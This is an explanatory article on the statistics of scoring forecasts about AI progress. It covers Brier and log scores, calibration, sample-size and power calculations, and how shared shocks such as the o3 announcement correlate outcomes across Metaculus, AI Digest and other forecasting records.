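# Small and correlated samples in scoring forecasts about AI

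## What a record of resolved AI questions contains

Forecasters of artificial intelligence make numerical predictions, such as the probability that a lab will announce a system, the date by which a model will win a competition, or a range for next year's score on a test. Websites and surveys have collected such forecasts since at least 2019. A question has *resolved* once its answer is known and an official has entered it, and anyone can then compare the forecast with the outcome. A forecaster's or platform's *record* is the set of its forecasts on resolved questions.

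People use these records to decide whose view of AI deserves weight. The records are hard to interpret because they are small and correlated samples. Few questions have resolved, and a single event, such as the release of ChatGPT in 2022 or of the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) in 2024, can affect the outcomes of many questions together.

### From question to outcome

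On Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast topics from scientific progress to geopolitics, a question starts with resolution criteria, a written rule for what will count as the answer. The author must decide early whether the question is about a fact or about what an organization reports. Under the default policy in Metaculus' *Question Checklist*, a question tracks the true answer unless its author specifically stresses otherwise. People enter and revise forecasts until the question closes. Metaculus' *Question Writing* allows only the platform's administrators to enter the answer after the event or the deadline, so the author cannot decide how the question resolves.

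Most questions about AI take one of three forms. A yes/no (or binary) question calls for a single probability. In late 2024, for example, AI Digest, an online publication about AI, invited readers to forecast whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium during 2025, which it did. A numeric question calls for probabilities spread over a range of values. The same survey included one on the best score that any model would reach on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (the answer was 40.7%). A date question works the same way, with dates in place of numbers. One example is the year in which an AI system would first reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which turned out to be 2025. On Metaculus, forecasters answer numeric and date questions by drawing a curve that is higher over the values they find more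 likely.

The recorded result of a forecasting question can be incomplete or change later, and some questions never resolve. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a review of the AI Digest survey by the research group Epoch AI, gives a final score on RE-Bench (a test of machine-learning engineering) that covers five of the benchmark's seven tasks and only one model, though others might have done better. The result for OSWorld, a test of computer use, changed from 66.3% to 72.6% after the review came out. Only ten of the survey's eleven questions resolved, because OpenAI dropped one of the risk categories during the year.

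People also change their forecasts while a question is open, so a platform needs a rule for scoring them. Metaculus averages over time, so if a first forecast stands for one day and a revised one for two, the revised one gets two-thirds of the weight. Questions of the form "Will X happen before 2030?" can resolve Yes on any day but No only at the deadline, so a forecaster could gain by starting near 100% and coming down later. To prevent this, Metaculus gives a score of zero to each day between an early resolution and the planned close, as its *Scores FAQ* explains. No such fix exists for the record as a whole. If someone tallies it before the deadlines have passed, all its resolved questions of this form will be Yes, and its resolved questions about when something will happen will be the ones whose events came soon.

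### The scores

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey put 60% on the cybersecurity rating going up, and it went up, so the score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it had not gone up, the score would have been 0.36. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so that is the usual baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing.

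The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and higher is better. The same 60% forecast scores ln 0.6 = −0.51, against ln 0.4 = −0.92 if the rating had not moved. The two rules differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. The worst possible Brier score is 1, while the log score has no floor. In Metaculus' worked example, going from 99% to 99.9% gains a forecaster 0.009 when the event happens and loses 2.3 when it does not, so one such miss can dominate a small record. For numeric and date questions, the log score uses the height of the forecaster's curve at the true value.

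The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, extends the Brier score to numeric and date questions. Stretch or shrink the question's scale so that it runs from 0 to 1. For every threshold x on it, the forecaster's curve implies a probability F(x) that the result will be at or below x, which amounts to a yes/no forecast. The CRPS is the average Brier score of all of them:

CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1{outcome ≤ x})² dx

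Here 1{outcome ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome is at or below x and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who put all the probability on a FrontierMath score of 60%, when the result was 40.7%, would get 0.193, the distance between the two. Lower scores are again better. A flat curve, the continuous equivalent of answering 50%, gets 0.083 if the outcome falls at the midpoint of the range and 0.333 if it falls at either end.

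All three rules are *proper*, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. A plausible rule may not be proper. Suppose the score were the probability given to the correct answer, and the question were whether a fair die will show a six. An honest forecast of 17% would earn 0.72 on average, while a dishonest 5% would earn 0.80.

### Accuracy, calibration and relative skill

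*Accuracy* is how close the forecasts came to the outcomes. An average score measures it, and the natural comparison is with a baseline such as forecasting 50% on every question. *Calibration* is how well stated probabilities match frequencies. Of the events a forecaster called 70% likely, about 70% should happen. Checking calibration takes many questions, because an analyst has to group forecasts by stated probability and count the outcomes in each group.

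A forecaster can have good calibration or a good Brier score without the other. Someone who says 50% to every coin flip is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25, no better than someone who knows nothing, because nobody can predict coin flips better than that. Metaculus contrasts coin flips with eclipses, which astronomers can time with near certainty. A forecaster who says 90% for a hundred events that all happen and 10% for a hundred that don't happen has an excellent Brier score of 0.01 but is miscalibrated, since they should have been more confident. The score also depends on how hard the questions were. Metaculus pointed out in a 2023 analysis of its AI questions that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse than 0.207 on average when the true probability is between 30% and 70%.

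*Relative skill* is whether one forecaster beats another. The difficulty of the questions matters less here, as long as both forecasters answered the same ones. Relative skill is measured by averaging the paired difference, which is one forecaster's score minus the other's on each question. Metaculus's Baseline score compares a forecast with chance, while its Peer score measures relative skill by comparing the forecast with everyone else's on the same question. Participants' Peer scores on any question sum to zero, so the best members of a crowd can earn high Peer scores on AI questions even if the crowd as a whole does badly.

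### Averages and their uncertainty

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% on ten yes/no questions and eight of the events happen. The Brier score is 0.04 on each of those eight questions and 0.64 on each of the other two, for an average of 0.16. The average would have been 0.22 if seven events had happened and 0.10 if nine had. One outcome changes the average by 0.06, which is large when this forecaster scores 0.09 better than someone who answers 50% on every question.

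The *standard error* measures that wobble. It is the standard deviation (the typical distance of a single score from the average, about 0.25 here) divided by the square root of the number of questions, which gives 0.25/√10 ≈ 0.08. If the forecaster answered a fresh batch of ten similar questions, the average would typically fall about that far from its long-run value. A 95% *confidence interval* extends about two standard errors either side of the average, here from 0.00 to 0.32. Intervals built this way contain the long-run average about 95% of the time. This one also contains 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, so ten questions are too few to distinguish the forecaster from somebody who does that.

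A *p-value* is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large by luck if there were no real difference. For the ten questions it is about 0.3. With forty questions and the same mix of hits and misses, the standard error halves to 0.04, the interval shrinks to about 0.08 to 0.24, and the p-value drops to about 0.02, which is below the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions.

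*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap of that size or larger more than nine times in ten. The high p-value means only that the data fit well with there being no difference between the teams, not that there is a 93.5% chance they are equal. Data from a small sample also fit well with many other possibilities.

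### How few questions there are

Besides its own 2023 analysis, Metaculus hosted a tournament on AI progress that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with strong results in earlier forecasting contests) in 2022, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first batch of that tournament's questions to resolve. Two smaller records have counts from 2026. *Predictions* is a scorecard of the forecasts made in the State of AI Report, an annual industry review. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed the forecasts he had made as a member of LEAP, a standing forecasting panel.

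| Record | Counted in | Questions asked | Resolved | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, all AI questions | 2023 | – | 152 (64 yes/no, 88 numeric or date) | 2,052 on yes/no, 1,114 on the rest |
| Metaculus AI progress tournament | June 2023 | 111 | 69 | 25 to 100 per question |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 2025 | 172 | 38, of which 4 were headline AI capability questions | 169 |
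| AI Digest survey for 2025 | early 2026 | 11 | 10 | 421 |
| State of AI Report's own predictions | 2026 | 78 | 69 | 1 publisher |
| Todd's LEAP forecasts | October 2026 | – | 5 | 1 |

The numbers in this column should not be added together. Metaculus included a series named "Forecasting AI Progress" in its 2023 count, so the first two rows very likely share questions. The rows also differ in what they contain. Metaculus's AI categories cover company funding, export bans and the popularity of research fields as well as what models can do, and most of the persuasion tournament's 38 questions are about topics such as bioweapons and the price of green hydrogen. The 69 calls from the State of AI Report were graded as hit (33), partial (13) or miss (23) without scored probabilities, so they can't be used to calculate a Brier score or test calibration. Todd's five include questions about the end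 of 2026, which he judged in October based on how things were going.

The spring 2026 round of the contest between bots and professionals had 297 scored questions on all kinds of topics, all about events due between January and May, according to Metaculus. Questions about where AI is heading tend to have longer deadlines, so few outcomes will be available for a while. The persuasion tournament's next wave resolves in 2030. AI Digest's survey for 2026 closed to entries in January, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, and the year it covers has not ended. No forecasts have resolved on the arrival of artificial general intelligence, the question that many readers care about most. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that good calibration on short, well-specified questions, such as a benchmark score by a given year,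 may not carry over to that one.

### Many forecasts, one outcome

The number of forecasts, in the right-hand column of the table, is a poor measure of sample size because all forecasts on a question are scored against the same outcome. The 2023 analysis had 24,180 individual forecasts but only 152 questions, or about 160 forecasts per question. Suppose a thousand people each give an event a probability of roughly 80%. Nearly all of them will score about 0.04 if it happens and about 0.64 if it does not. Adding another forecaster would reveal almost nothing more about the crowd than the outcome has already shown.

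In the AI Digest survey, respondents could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and they gave 906 usable ranges across seven questions. For the combined annualized revenue of three AI companies, 57.7% of 111 ranges contained the true figure, by Epoch AI's count. All 111 results depend on that one figure. Revenue was $30.4 billion against a median forecast of $16 billion, and if it had been near the median, many of the misses would have been hits. The survey therefore provides seven outcomes for judging the group's calibration.

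A little algebra shows what extra forecasters do buy. Write each score as an overall average, plus a part that everyone shares on that question (it came out in a surprising way, say), plus a part peculiar to the individual. Let Q be the variance of the shared part, F the variance of the individual part, n the number of questions and m the number of forecasters on each. If all these parts are independent of one another, then

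variance of the average score = Q/n + F/(n × m)

Adding forecasters shrinks the second term toward zero but doesn't change the first. For illustration, suppose Q and F are equal and there are 64 questions with 164 forecasts each, which is about what Metaculus had for its yes/no questions. An analyst who treated all 10,496 forecasts as independent would report a standard error about nine times too small.

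The individual part is still useful. Averaging it out makes a crowd's median steadier than most of its members, and differences between people on the same question make it possible to measure their relative skill. How well we can judge the crowd itself depends mainly on n, the number of questions, and Q/n falls as fast as the formula implies only if surprises on different questions are independent.

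## How much luck a score contains when questions are independent

Surprises on different questions are independent when knowing how one question came out would not help anyone guess the next. Even in this easiest case, a score based on a few dozen questions contains a lot of luck.

### The lucky part of a Brier score

Take a forecaster who gives an event probability p, and suppose that p is exactly right. The event happens with probability p, for a score of (1 − p)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − p, for a score of p². The expected score is

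p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

A forecaster who correctly gives an event an 80% chance should expect a Brier score of 0.16, and one who correctly gives 60% should expect 0.24. No one could expect to do better on those questions without knowing more. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, simulated perfect forecasts for two sets of medical risks and got typical scores of 0.168 on one and 0.054 on the other. The scores differed only because the risks did. Average Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore a poor guide to who forecasts better.

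Luck moves the actual score away from the expected one. If o is the outcome (1 or 0), then

(o − p)² = p(1 − p) + (o − p)(1 − 2p)

The first term is the expected score and the second is luck. At 80%, the luck term is −0.12 if the event happens and +0.48 if it does not, which gives the familiar scores of 0.04 and 0.64. For a calibrated forecaster the luck term averages to zero, and its variance is

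p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)²

The statistician David Spiegelhalter based a calibration test on this term in 1986. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) derives the test from the Brier score in the same way.

The variance is zero at 50%, because that forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens. It peaks at about 15% and 85%, where the standard deviation of a single score is 0.25. The standard error of a calibrated forecaster's average is therefore at most 0.25/√n, or 0.031 for 64 questions, the number of yes/no questions in Metaculus's 2023 analysis. The table gives the figures for someone who makes the same correct forecast on every question. The results for 40% and 30% are the same as those for 60% and 70%, and so on.

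| Forecast | Expected score | Standard deviation of one score | Standard error with 64 questions | Questions needed for the lead over 0.25 to equal two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.098 | 0.012 | 384 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.183 | 0.023 | 84 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.240 | 0.030 | 29 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.240 | 0.030 | 9 |

A forecaster who gives every event a 60% chance, and is right to, knows something, but it would take nearly 400 questions to distinguish their score from the 0.25 baseline. Confident forecasters need far fewer questions if they are right.

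Standard errors are a poor guide when forecasts are close to 0% or 100%. A forecaster who rightly gives 99% on each of 64 questions has an expected average score of 0.0099, with a standard error of 0.012. A little more than half the time, they will have no misses and average 0.0001, and a single miss raises the average to 0.015, so the average is rarely close to the expected score. Even 64 forecasts with no misses would not show whether the right probability was 99% or 99.9%.

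Forecasting errors raise a Brier score surprisingly little. Hoessly shows that being off by ε adds ε² on average, whatever the true probability. Being off by ten percentage points on every question therefore adds only 0.01, about a third of the standard error for 80% forecasts on 64 questions. When Hoessly drew the true probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, a perfect forecaster's average over 300 questions fell between 0.144 and 0.190 in 95% of simulations. Random errors of up to 20 points shifted that range only to 0.156–0.203. By the square-root rule, the perfect forecaster's range on 64 questions would be roughly 0.12 to 0.22.

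### The 2023 dispute over "near chance"

In March 2023, Vasco Grilo's *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* reported an average Brier score of 0.237 for the crowd's forecasts in Metaculus's "Artificial intelligence" category, which it called close to random. The same month, a commenter on the forum post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* said that the site's AI forecasts were no more reliable than chance. Another commenter asked what "chance" meant, and the definition matters a good deal.

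Metaculus replied on May 30 that the 0.237 came from a small subset of its AI questions, and that the crowd scored 0.207 on all 64. It also pointed out that random guesses would average 0.33, while forecasting 50% on every question would score 0.25.

Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors*, counted 46 questions in that category in April, with a score of 0.234, against 0.210 for the 64 questions in all AI categories. The 18 questions outside the category therefore averaged about 0.15. The gap between 0.234 and 0.15 is only about one and a half standard errors for groups of that size, so neither side could learn much from which questions they included. Grilo also tried a forecaster who used only the share of earlier questions in the same categories that had resolved Yes. This scored 0.248, so base rates helped very little.

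Suppose a hypothetical crowd gives every event a probability of either 75% or 25%. Each question scores 0.0625 if the outcome the crowd thought more likely happens (a hit) and 0.5625 if it doesn't (a miss). If the crowd is calibrated, its expected result on 64 questions is 16 misses, for an average score of 0.1875. With 24 misses, the average would be 0.25. The real crowd's average of 0.207 is equivalent to between 18 and 19 misses.

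Metaculus ran a simulation of this kind with the real forecasts. It let each question resolve Yes with a probability equal to the crowd's average forecast, independently of the others, and repeated this many times. A perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The made-up crowd has 19 or more misses about 23% of the time, which is almost the same. So a score of 0.207 is not good evidence that the crowd was miscalibrated.

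The score of 0.207 is also weak evidence that the crowd was calibrated. If events that the made-up crowd called 75% likely happened 64% of the time, its expected result would be 23 misses and a score of 0.24, but it would still score better than 0.207 about one time in eight. Metaculus did not claim that the crowd was perfectly calibrated, but it argued that nobody can conclude that the crowd is "near chance" if the data cannot rule out calibration. That doesn't follow, because someone who says 50% to every coin flip is calibrated but does no better than chance. Settling the question requires a direct comparison with chance, and there are two reasonable ones.

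One meaning of "chance" is that the crowd's forecasts had nothing to do with what happened. If each of the made-up crowd's calls had a 50% probability of being right, it would average 32 misses and a score of 0.31. It would get 18 or fewer misses less than one time in a thousand, so the critics were wrong if this is what they meant by chance.

The other is that the crowd knew something, but was so overconfident that it would do no better in the long run than somebody who always says 50%. Such a crowd would average 24 misses, and would get 18 or fewer about 8% of the time. The actual crowd is probably better than that baseline, but with only 64 questions there is a real possibility that it isn't. Metaculus's description of 0.207 as "significantly better" than chance is too strong if chance is meant in this sense. Both calculations assume independent outcomes, as did Metaculus's simulation.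 If the outcomes were correlated, luck would be a better explanation.

The evidence from the 88 numeric and date questions was stronger. The crowd's average CRPS was 0.096, against 0.172 for a flat curve. Metaculus used a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing new sets of questions from the original set, to see how much the average could fluctuate. Fewer than 0.1% of the fluctuations were bad enough to bring the crowd down to the flat curve's score. This is good evidence that the crowd knew more than the range of possible answers, again if the questions were independent. But a flat curve is easier to beat than a simple trend line, because it does not use even the current value of the quantity being forecast.

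*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (June 2023) evaluated the forecasts Metaculus makes by combining users' predictions, as they stood when each question closed. According to Open Philanthropy, about 70% of these forecasts did better than a flat curve. Their average log score was 0.701, where a flat curve scores 0, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numeric and date questions on Metaculus. The AI questions may have been harder, or the forecasters may have been worse at them.

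### Comparing two forecasters

Metaculus also compared the crowd with the Metaculus Prediction, an algorithm that gives more weight to users with good records and then pushes the result toward 0 or 1. The algorithm scored 0.182 on the yes/no questions against the crowd's 0.207, and Metaculus called it superior. On the numeric and date questions, the crowd did better, scoring 0.096 against the algorithm's 0.103. Could luck explain the gap of 0.025 on the 64 yes/no questions?

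The right way to find out is to look at the paired difference on each question. Suppose that one forecaster says 70% and another 60%. If the event happens, the first scores better by 0.07, and if it does not, the second scores better by 0.13. If 70% is the true probability, the first forecaster leads by 0.01 on average, which is the squared error of the second. In general, for forecasts a and b and true probability q,

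standard deviation of the paired difference = 2 × |a − b| × √(q(1 − q))

The standard deviation of the difference between the two forecasters' scores is 0.092 here. If they had answered different questions, even equally hard ones, it would have been 0.205, and the comparison would have needed five times as many questions for the same precision. Asking both the same questions helps because a surprising outcome worsens both scores, so most of its effect cancels in the difference.

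Comparing two forecasters on the same questions still leaves some luck in the result. As their probabilities get closer, the noise in the score gap shrinks in proportion to the distance between them, but the expected gap shrinks with the square of that distance. Halving the disagreement therefore quadruples the number of questions needed to see who is better.

*Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets*, written by a Metaculus employee who declared the conflict of interest, compares scores on 64 yes/no questions that appeared on both Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market site. Metaculus averaged 0.084 and Manifold 0.107, a significant difference on a paired test. For a gap of 0.023 to be significant with 64 questions, the standard deviation of the paired difference has to be below about 0.09, so the two sites' forecasts must usually have been close. The questions were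 not randomly selected, and Metaculus had many more forecasters on them, so the result does not show that one platform's method is better.

Metaculus was ahead on 48 of the 64 questions, but counting wins is less reliable than comparing average scores because it rewards overconfidence. If events have an 80% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 90% will beat one who says 80% four times out of five. The first forecaster will still have a worse score in the long run, because the penalty on the fifth question outweighs the gains on the other four.

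In *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* (Metaculus Journal), Nikos Bosse tested how often the better forecaster gets the better score. In each of 1,000 runs, Bosse drew 1,000 true probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, then drew each question's outcome independently. A perfect forecaster gave the true probabilities, and the others gave those probabilities with random noise added to the log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On that scale, a move from 94.5% to 99.5% is much larger than one from 50% to 55%. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 1. With a standard deviation of 0.5, forecasts were 6.5 percentage points off on average. With a standard deviation of 1, a forecast that should be 50% would typically become something like 27% or 73%.

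The perfect forecaster's average log score was −0.501 and the noisiest forecaster's was −0.581. Bosse then ran a paired t-test, which compares the average difference with its standard error, on sets of independent questions of various sizes. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the test detected a significant difference less than half the time. In a tournament of 50 independent questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and the forecaster with half as much noise did so 24% of the time.

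A reader of Bosse's post gave a version that can be checked with a binomial calculator. Each event has a 45% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 45% while the other always says 55%. The forecaster who says 55% is worse, but gets the better score whenever more than half the events happen. The chance of this is 24% with 51 questions and 8% with 201.

A win is weak evidence, because someone has to win even when both forecasters are equally good. Over 50 questions, a perfect forecaster would beat Bosse's noisiest forecaster 92% of the time, while a forecaster would beat an equally good one 50% of the time. Knowing only that A beat B therefore less than doubles the odds that A is much better than B rather than equally good.

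Another reader asked whether a gap matters if a hundred questions can't reveal it. The reply under the post was that it matters when a forecaster is consistently ten percentage points off, even if the usual tests have trouble detecting the error. The Brier score may barely change, but someone who is told a risk is 5% when it is really 15% will prepare too little for it.

Rankings from small contests can vary widely. In *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, a participant in the forecasting site Good Judgment Open reports finishing anywhere from the top 0.1% to about the 60th percentile on different sets of questions. The best result came on a set of a dozen questions. The participant had given many of the events about a 20% chance when the crowd gave them 40%, and none of the events happened. The worst result came mostly from one question.

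In 2024, Metaculus compared AI bots with a team of professional forecasters. One bot ranked 40th among the bots overall but first on the questions that the professionals had also answered. Part of the reason was a single question about a music award, which the professionals had not answered. The bot lost 383 points on it by giving a 1% chance to an outcome that happened. The 95% confidence interval for the bot's average lead over the professionals was −14 to 28 points. Metaculus concluded that forecasting tournaments are much noisier than most people, including its own staff, would expect.

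### How many questions a comparison needs

*Statistical power* is the probability that a test will detect a difference that really exists. A paired test with the conventional threshold declares a difference when the average gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, luck will put the observed gap below the threshold half the time, for a power of 50%. To get to 80%, the usual target, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. The standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the paired difference. If the true gap is δ, then

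n = (2.8 × s/δ)²

A perfect forecaster would have a true lead of 0.02 over someone who is about 14 points off on every question. With a paired standard deviation of 0.15, the formula gives (2.8 × 7.5)² = 441, or about 440 questions. The table covers other cases.

| True gap in Brier score | s = 0.10 | s = 0.15 | s = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 785 | 1,770 | 3,140 |
| 0.02 | 196 | 440 | 785 |
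| 0.03 | 87 | 196 | 350 |
| 0.05 | 31 | 71 | 126 |

With 64 questions and s = 0.15, the power to detect a gap of 0.02 is about 19%. The observed gap has to be at least 0.037 to be significant, so any significant gap will be at least 1.8 times the true one.

Metaculus published the two averages, 0.182 and 0.207, without the standard deviation s of the paired differences, so the standard error of the lead can be calculated only for assumed values of s. On 64 questions, a lead of 0.025 is two standard errors if s is 0.10 and 1.3 if s is 0.15. A low s is plausible because the Metaculus Prediction starts from the same users' forecasts as the crowd's median. But Grilo's table from April gave the Metaculus Prediction an average of 0.160 on 64 AI questions, which shows how much the figure could change between two tallies within weeks. In 2023, it was reasonable to guess that the Metaculus Prediction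 was better than the crowd's median on AI questions.

Bosse's results fit the same formula. If a forecaster wins 24% of 50-question contests against a perfect forecaster, the true gap between their scores must be about 0.7 standard errors at 50 questions and 1.0 at 100. A test on 100 questions would then detect the gap only about 17% of the time, and reaching 80% power would take close to 800 questions. For the noisiest forecaster, about 200 would be enough.

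Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, used Bosse's 24% to question a 2024 finding by Schoenegger and colleagues that language models matched a human crowd, because that finding was based on only 30 questions. Lu's own test had 334. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.135 and 0.154, with standard errors of about 0.010 and 0.014. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap would be 0.017, almost as large as the 0.019 gap. They answered the same questions, so the paired standard error is probably smaller, but the two averages aren't enough to calculate it.

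One way to get more questions is to automate writing and resolving them. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) produced 1,499 questions this way in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, and the three models they tested had Brier scores of 0.134, 0.149 and 0.179. With s = 0.15, that many independent questions would give 80% power to detect a gap of about 0.011, enough to tell all three models apart. Questions about the direction of AI are harder to produce in bulk because the number of major releases and benchmark records each year is limited.

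## How one event settles many AI questions

When the AI Digest survey opened on November 30, 2024, the best score on FrontierMath was 2%, and the best on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, was 55%. In December, while the survey was still open, OpenAI announced a reasoning model called o3 and reported scores of 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. According to AI Digest, o3's FrontierMath score already exceeded the median of the end-of-2025 forecasts made before the announcement.

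Epoch AI reports that the median forecast before the announcement was about 30 points below the final 40.7%, and the median after the announcement was about 10 points above it. The early respondents were not necessarily worse forecasters, because they answered before an event that changed the outlook for at least two questions.

The jump was smaller than it looked. AI Digest did not count the 71.7% because it came from the best of five attempts at each problem, and o3 scored only 18.7% in Epoch AI's own tests on FrontierMath. The starting figures for the survey's other three benchmarks hardly changed.

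ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022, affected a wider range of questions. It brought users and investors to language models, so it affected questions about company funding and revenue as well as test scores. Each release was a *shared shock*, one event that moves the outcomes of many questions together.

### A common pace of AI

Banks face a similar problem when a recession makes many borrowers default at once. *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts* (2026) sets out a standard model for it, named after Oldrich Vasicek. Applied to forecasting questions, the model gives question i a hidden variable

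Xᵢ = √r × F + √(1 − r) × εᵢ

F is the pace of AI over the period and is the same for every question. εᵢ is the part specific to each question, such as whether anyone runs a particular benchmark. F and the εᵢ are independent standard normal variables. The event happens if Xᵢ is above a threshold, set so that the event has overall probability p. Any two of the X variables have correlation r, the *latent correlation*. If r is 0, the questions are independent, and if r is 1, the pace of AI decides all of them.

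Once F is known, the questions are independent again, and each event has probability

Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) + √r × F) / √(1 − r) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With r = 0.3, a 50% event becomes a 74% event if AI moves one standard deviation faster than expected, and a 26% event if it moves one standard deviation slower. A 20% event becomes 36% or 5%.

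The outcomes are less correlated than the hidden variables, because a yes or no records only which side of the threshold X fell on. For two 50% questions,

outcome correlation = (2/π) × arcsin(r)

For two 50% events, the outcome correlation is about 0.19 at r = 0.3 and one-third at r = 0.5. *COSTA* (2026), a paper on experiments in networks, derives the formula for other probabilities. Two 10% events with r = 0.3 have an outcome correlation of about 0.13, but the chance that both happen is 2.2%, compared with 1% if they were independent. *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) gives a formula for three 50% events. The chance that all three happen is 20% at r = 0.3, compared with 12.5% if they were independent.

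Even at 0.19, the effect of correlation doesn't average out over many questions. If 64 events each have a 50% chance and are independent, between 40% and 60% of them will happen about nine times in ten. With r = 0.3, the range that covers nine in ten cases is roughly 14% to 86%, and adding more questions barely narrows it. At r = 0.5, every share from none to all is equally likely in a large set. At higher correlations, the results pile up near none and all. *Estimating Default Probability and Correlation using Stan* (2024) plots this pattern for loans.

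One period provides only one draw of F. Suppose a crowd gives each of 64 events a 50% chance, and 45 of them happen. The count alone can't tell us whether the crowd was biased or AI moved unusually fast. *Identifiability of Contagion Components* shows why for loans. The Vasicek model gives exactly the same probabilities for the number of defaults in one period as a model in which all borrowers share a default probability that varies at random.

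Nobody has a good estimate of r for AI questions, and 0.3 is only an illustration. Epoch AI notes that models' scores on the survey's five benchmarks are quite correlated, perhaps because the benchmarks measure the same underlying capability. But only the correlation between surprises matters here, so a shared rise in scores that forecasters already expect doesn't count. In 2025, the best score beat the median forecast by 20 points on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and fell 7 points short on SWE-bench Verified, so r is probably well below 1.

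### When the shock changes the average score

The luck in a Brier score is (o − p)(1 − 2p), as the previous section explained. If the forecast p is below 50%, the event happening makes the score worse than expected. If p is above 50%, the event happening makes the score better. For two questions,

covariance of the scores = (1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂) × covariance of the outcomes

The product is positive when both forecasts are on the same side of 50% and negative when they are on opposite sides. A forecast of exactly 50% always scores 0.25, so no shock can change its score.

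Suppose a forecaster correctly gives 20% to each of a set of events that faster AI progress makes more likely. The expected score is 0.16. With r = 0.3, the average score will be about 0.26 if AI moves one standard deviation faster than expected, and 0.07 if it moves one standard deviation slower. Another forecaster, with a different set of such events, correctly gives 20% to half of them and 80% to the other half. The expected score is again 0.16, but the average will be about 0.163 in either case, because better scores on one half offset worse scores on the other.

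One event can move many scores in the same direction when the forecasts lean the same way about the pace of AI, however the questions are worded. For example, giving 80% to "Will no model pass 50%?" is the same forecast as giving 20% to "Will a model pass 50%?", and it gets the same score.

In the AI Digest survey's questions about OpenAI's risk ratings, the luck terms partly cancelled out. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy (a model's ability to act without human control) and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. The luck terms were −0.08, −0.105 and +0.28, which averaged +0.03. If the first two medians had been 40% and 35%, the average would have been +0.20.

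Numeric questions differ because a result can be surprising in either direction, so a forecaster whose curve is centered correctly does badly in both fast and slow periods. If the curve is normal, the log score falls with the square of the surprise. The squares of two normal variables with correlation r have a correlation of r², which is only 0.09 when r = 0.3. If all of the forecaster's curves are one standard deviation too low, the correlation between the scores rises to 0.23, so a consistent bias makes a record more vulnerable to shared shocks.

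Forecasters can also make the same mistake on many questions. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, and Todd found that his forecasts were often halfway between the faster trend and the older one. He also thought of benchmark scores in percentage points, when on a logarithmic scale going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as 10% to 20%. Both errors made his forecasts too low on several questions.

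### Comparing forecasters who were surprised together

A shared shock affects the comparison between two forecasters less than it affects either one's score. If they give forecasts a and b to an event with true probability q, the luck in their paired difference is

−2(a − b)(o − q)

If two forecasters both said 20%, the outcome changes their scores equally, so the difference between them stays at zero. If one said 20% and the other 25%, the outcome can change that difference by 0.10, while it can change the first forecaster's score by 0.60.

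The smaller effect can still decide which forecaster scores better. Suppose the correct probability is 20% for each of a large set of events, and the better forecaster says 20% on every question while the worse one says 25%. In the long run the better forecaster leads by 0.0025. With r = 0.3, however, the worse forecaster will be ahead by 0.014 if AI moves one standard deviation faster than expected and behind by 0.018 if it moves one standard deviation slower, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the pace of AI. If the worse forecaster instead said 25% on half the questions and 15% on the other half, the effect of the shock would cancel out, and the better one would lead by about 0.0025 either way.

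People who are bullish on one AI question tend to be bullish on others. AI Digest found that responses to most of its questions were positively correlated with each other. The difference between two forecasters therefore tends to have the same sign across many questions, so the effects of a shock don't cancel out.

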